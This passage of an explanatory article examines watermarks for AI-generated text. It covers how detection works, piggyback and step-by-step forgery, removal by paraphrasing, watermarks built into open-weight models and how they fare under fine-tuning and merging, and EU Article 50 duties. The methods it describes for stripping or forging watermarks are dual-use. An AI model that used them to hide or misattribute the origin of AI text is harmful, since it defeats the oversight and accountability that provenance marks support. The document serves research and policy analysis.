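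The test can't detect some kinds of spoofing. In piggyback spoofing, the attacker takes a genuine answer and changes a few words, for example by adding "not" to a piece of medical advice. The test misses this because most of the text does come from the model. Gloaguen and colleagues consider piggybacking less of a threat because the attacker needs a new answer for each forgery and can't stray far from what the model will write. That is true of mass forgery, but piggybacking is probably the easiest method for someone who wants a single embarrassing quotation, and it requires no knowledge of the watermark.

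In step-by-step spoofing, the attacker keeps querying the watermarked model while writing each forged text, which is expensive. Some versions also need the detector. This is a reason to restrict access to detectors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to do, because forgers could use unlimited anonymous queries to check their work.

Gloaguen and colleagues also suspect that a forger who adapts while learning the green lists could avoid leaving the telltale correlation. Zhang and colleagues call their 2026 attack "adaptive", but the forger still learns from a fixed collection of answers and adapts only while writing. The forger should therefore have the same gaps in knowledge, though this needs testing.

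### A watermark as evidence

The group was cautious in public from the start. In March 2024, Staab told MIT Technology Review that the best watermarks did not meet regulators' requirements. Jovanović still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI text, but wanted more research before large-scale use. "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful," he said. Both spoke before Google announced SynthID-Text and before Gloaguen's test existed. By 2025 the group was somewhat more optimistic about forgery, and wrote that current spoofing attacks were "less effective than previously thought".

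How strongly a watermark supports an accusation depends on who is accused. In a plagiarism case, forgery is usually unlikely, since few people would go to that trouble to frame a student. False positives that arise by chance and innocent uses of AI matter more. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, describes Claude's watermark as a basis for inferring whether, or perhaps how much, someone used Claude. The watermark can't show what they used it for. For example, a student who writes an essay in Turkish and has Claude translate it will hand in fully watermarked text, but using Claude this way may or may not break the course's rules.

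A university should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. It would first need to know the detector's false positive rate, the length of the text and how many essays it had screened. It could then look at drafts and talk to the student to settle how the essay was written, which the watermark can't establish.

Forgery is a serious possibility when a watermark is used as evidence against a company, because an attacker may gain a lot by attributing harmful text to a well-known model. The provider can run Gloaguen's test, but it also has the strongest interest in the outcome. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would wrongly classify about one genuine text in a hundred as forged, so a provider that tested enough texts would find a few to disown. An authority could reduce this risk by fixing the texts and the threshold in advance, or by having an independent expert run the test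 under confidentiality. If the provider keeps records of its model's answers, searching them for the disputed text would often be more informative than either the detector or the test.

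## What it proves when no watermark is found

When a detector finds no watermark, either a person or an AI model may have written the text. Someone may have rewritten AI text until the watermark disappeared. The text may come from a model that never had a watermark, or from one that lost it when somebody modified the model. It may also be too short or too predictable for the detector to find a watermark, or carry a different provider's watermark.

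A negative result makes it less likely that AI wrote a text. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays and AI wrote 200 of them. For 120 of those, the student used a model whose detector the university has and handed in the text unchanged. The detector flags 90% of these, or 108, and no others, which leaves 892 unflagged essays, of which AI wrote 92. An unflagged essay has about a 10% chance of being AI-written, compared with 20% before the test. The figure depends heavily on how many students rewrite their text or use an unmarked model, and the university can't observe either.

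### Text without a usable watermark

Providers may lawfully leave a good deal of AI text unmarked. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50(2) does not cover source code or very short outputs such as image captions. The guidelines also exempt AI translation as a minor alteration, although Claude marks its translations. A company that doesn't offer its system in the EU has no duty merely because its output unforeseeably ends up there.

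The exemption for source code makes technical sense because a model has few choices of wording when it writes code. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. On code, the detector scored 0.55 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 25–31% of the code samples, the watermark did not change any characters. Detection worked better on prose and improved with length.

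The type of detector matters too: *TextSeal* (2026) reports that SynthID-Text's trained Bayesian detector gets much worse on text unlike its training data.

### Removal by paraphrasing

Even a long text with a strong watermark can lose the watermark when it is paraphrased. Jovanović and colleagues used an off-the-shelf paraphrasing model to try to remove the SynthID-Text watermark from texts of about 1,000 tokens. They counted an attempt as successful if the result was a good paraphrase and the detector, set to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, no longer flagged it. More than 90% of attempts succeeded, although the paraphraser had no information about the watermark. The same paraphraser succeeded only 2% and 26% of the time against two older Red-Green watermarks.

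These tests used a local Llama2-7B model, so the rate for Gemini or Claude may differ, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed SynthID's watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it.

Google states in its developer documentation that SynthID-Text is not designed to stop motivated adversaries directly, but that it can make AI text harder to misuse and can be combined with other methods. Defenders of watermarking add that most users never try to remove a mark. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into an email has no reason to, so even a fragile watermark would identify a lot of ordinary AI text.

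That reply is convincing as long as the result has few consequences for the writer. If universities start to penalise flagged essays, more students will have a reason to paraphrase. A negative result is therefore less informative when the writer expected a check, especially if being flagged carried a penalty.

The law also covers paraphrasing tools. The guidelines require a mark on rewritten text when the rewriting changes its style, structure and meaning. If a person rewrites a ChatGPT answer with Claude, the new text will normally carry Claude's watermark. To get text with no watermark, they need a paraphraser that doesn't add one, and open-weight models make those easy to find.

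### Why resisting forgery makes removal easier

SynthID-Text is easy to remove partly because of the four-token context that makes it hard to forge. The detector can recognise a token's colour only if the token and all the tokens in its context are unchanged. If an editor changes a share r of the tokens at random, the share that remains usable is

(1 − r)^(h + 1)

where h is the context size. With 10% of the tokens changed, 81% remain usable at h = 1, but only 59% at h = 4. With 30% changed, the shares are 49% and 17%.

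The surplus of green tokens shrinks in proportion, because a token with a damaged context is green only by chance. In the earlier 200-token example with a z-score of 4.9, randomly changing 10% of the tokens lowers the expected score to just under 4 at h = 1 and to 2.9 at h = 4. With a detection threshold of 4, the text is borderline at h = 1 and clearly missed at h = 4. The formula is only a rough guide for paraphrasers, which change far more than 10% of the words but often leave whole phrases intact.

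Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of SynthID-Text's weakness against paraphrasing to the context size. They suspect that tournament sampling also contributes, but their experiments don't show whether it does.

The European Commission defines robustness as the ability to identify a provider's AI content after common alterations and adversarial attacks. By that definition, SynthID-Text does badly against paraphrasing. An authority could reasonably ask why a provider chose a four-token context when older schemes resisted the same paraphraser much better. The provider could answer that those schemes were much easier to forge, and that the law does not rank resistance to removal above resistance to forgery.

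### Building a watermark into an open-weight model

A company that runs its own model can add the watermark when the program draws each token. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the user runs the software and can skip the watermarking step. The watermark has to be in the weights, the numbers that determine the probability of each token, so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text.

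The most common way to do this is distillation. The provider makes two copies of a model. The first copy, the teacher, stays fixed and has a normal watermarking step. The second, the student, learns to produce the teacher's watermarked probabilities without that step. Training minimises

L(θ) = Σ KL(W(p₀(· | x₍<t₎)) ‖ p_θ(· | x₍<t₎))

Here p₀ and p_θ are the original model's and the student's next-token probabilities given the preceding text, x₍<t₎. W is the watermarking step. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over all positions in the training texts. After training, the student favours green tokens without the watermarking step, so the provider can use the same detector as before.

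Another method, GaussMark, skips the training. The provider uses the key to generate random noise and adds a small amount of it to selected weights. To test a text, the detector computes how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely, and checks whether the direction of that change matches the noise.

Forgery matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and have it write harmful text with a genuine watermark. The watermark can indicate which model wrote a text, but it is poor evidence that the model's developer is to blame.

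### Does the watermark survive changes to the model?

People often modify open-weight models before using them, by compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, merging them with other models, or fine-tuning them (training them further on new text). *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) introduced durability as a requirement, meaning that the watermark should still be detectable after such changes.

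They put several watermarks into Llama2-7B, modified the model and had each version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of texts in which the detector found the watermark at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Change to the model | Distilled Red-Green | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight (NF4) | 98% | 97% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
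| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 75% | 69% |
| Full fine-tuning on general text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on general text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Compression does little damage to the watermark because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on general text teaches the model ordinary word choices again, which probably explains why the preference for green tokens fades. A developer who only wants to improve the model's writing can therefore destroy the watermark by accident.

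The figures for fine-tuning on maths look better partly because the test texts were general English. Detection fell further on mathematical text. A watermark can therefore be weakest on the subject a firm adapted the model for.

With 100 texts per setting, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 5% false positive rate is also lenient, since it would flag one human text in 20. Detection would be even lower at a threshold strict enough to justify accusing someone.

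More training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive later fine-tuning. In a small experiment with a GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the watermark on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general text, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 63%, compared with 47% for the standard method. The gain is modest for more than 200 times as much data, and the researchers warn that the approach would be expensive for larger models.

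### Training the watermark to survive merging

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, made more progress on merges. Their method simulates a merge at every training step by blending the weights of the student, θ, with those of the unmarked original, θ₀:

θ_merged = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

The program picks a random value between 0.1 and 1 for α, the student's share of the blended model, then adjusts the student so that the blend matches the watermarked teacher. When α is 0.1, the student has to learn a watermark that survives heavy dilution.

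In the main experiments, which used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a false positive rate of 1%, the new method raised detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the watermarked model on maths and another on German, then merged the two with equal weight. Detection on German text was 70% with the new method, compared with 22% with ordinary distillation. On maths it was 53% compared with 8%, and on English 47% compared with 35%.

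These are large improvements, but a detector that misses half the texts still provides little information about the ones it doesn't flag. The method also offers little protection against fine-tuning itself. Detection on German text fell from 99% to 17% after the German fine-tuning alone, and detection on maths fell from 96% to 24% after the maths fine-tuning.

The watermark also slightly lowers the model's quality. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 67.6%, and its score on the maths test GSM8K fell from 85.0% to 81.9%. Ordinary distillation lowers the scores about as much, so the drop comes from the watermark and not from the protection against merging. Developers who compete on such scores have a reason to leave the watermark out.

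For durability against fine-tuning, Scharff and colleagues cite work by Jiaqi Xue and others, first titled *PRO* and now *OpenMarkX* (2025). During training, the method estimates how the weights would shift if someone tried to unlearn the watermark, and trains the model to keep the watermark despite that shift. Fine-tuning still weakens the watermark, but more slowly than with the best competing methods. At a 5% false positive rate, detection was 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for those methods.

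*OpenStamp* (2026) builds the watermark into the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. It reports better resistance to fine-tuning and paraphrasing than earlier methods, but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work. Without such guarantees, it is hard to say how often the detector would flag human text.

### Diffusion models and fingerprints

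Gloaguen and his colleagues published two papers at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* covers models that can fill in a text's words in any order. An ordinary Red-Green scheme fails on these models because the preceding tokens may not exist yet when the model picks a word. The new scheme averages over the tokens that might appear there, and the usual detector can find the watermark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* describes a way to identify a model instead of a text. The owner trains the model to watermark only its answers in a chosen domain, such as French. If the owner suspects that a company's chatbot secretly runs on their model, they can ask it questions in French and test the answers for the watermark. A fingerprint could help an authority find out which model a service uses, but it can't show who wrote a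 particular essay.

### EU rules for open-weight models

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from Article 50. A chatbot is a system, so its provider must mark the output even if the software is open-source. Model weights published on their own are a component rather than a system. According to the European Commission, those who publish such components have no duty under Article 50, though the guidelines encourage them to build in marking where this is proportionate and feasible. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, marking may also be part of the developer's separate duty to reduce that risk.

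A firm that builds a service on an open-weight model and offers it under its own name is a provider and must mark the output. It may rely on the model developer's watermark, but it remains responsible for whether that watermark meets the legal standard.

The durability results show that the firm can reasonably rely on a distilled watermark if it only compresses the model, since the watermark will probably survive. If the firm fine-tunes the model on its own documents, it can't assume this and would have to test the finished version, particularly on the subjects its customers write about. It would usually be easier to add a watermark as the service samples each token, because the firm controls that step and Google has published the code for SynthID-Text. The firm can therefore fulfil the duty the law places on it.

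The law leaves a gap when people download a model's weights and run them privately. It doesn't require the model's developer to mark the output, and there is no hosting service to add a watermark. Software that bundles a model with a chat window may count as a system under the law, but users can switch off the software's watermark, and authorities have no practical way to check what people run at home.

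Earlier drafts of the Code of Practice included measures to narrow this gap. The first draft suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The second draft required signatories to implement marking at the model level, according to Conventus Law. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, still listed the requirements for open-weight models among four areas of that draft that needed strengthening.

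The final Code published by the European Commission is softer. Model developers can choose whether to sign it, and it encourages those who do to make compliance easier for downstream firms. PLMJ likewise describes building the watermark into the model as a recommendation.

The research partly supports this retreat. The guidelines do not require providers to use methods that are still experimental, and no published watermark reliably survives fine-tuning. But the compression results weaken the case for imposing no duty at all. Many people run a downloaded model without retraining it, and a built-in watermark would mark their text by default. The argument that most users don't try to remove watermarks applies to them too.

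Even a stricter Code would have had a limited effect, because it binds only its signatories, and the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models have not signed it. A new rule also cannot add a watermark to copies of older models that people have already downloaded.
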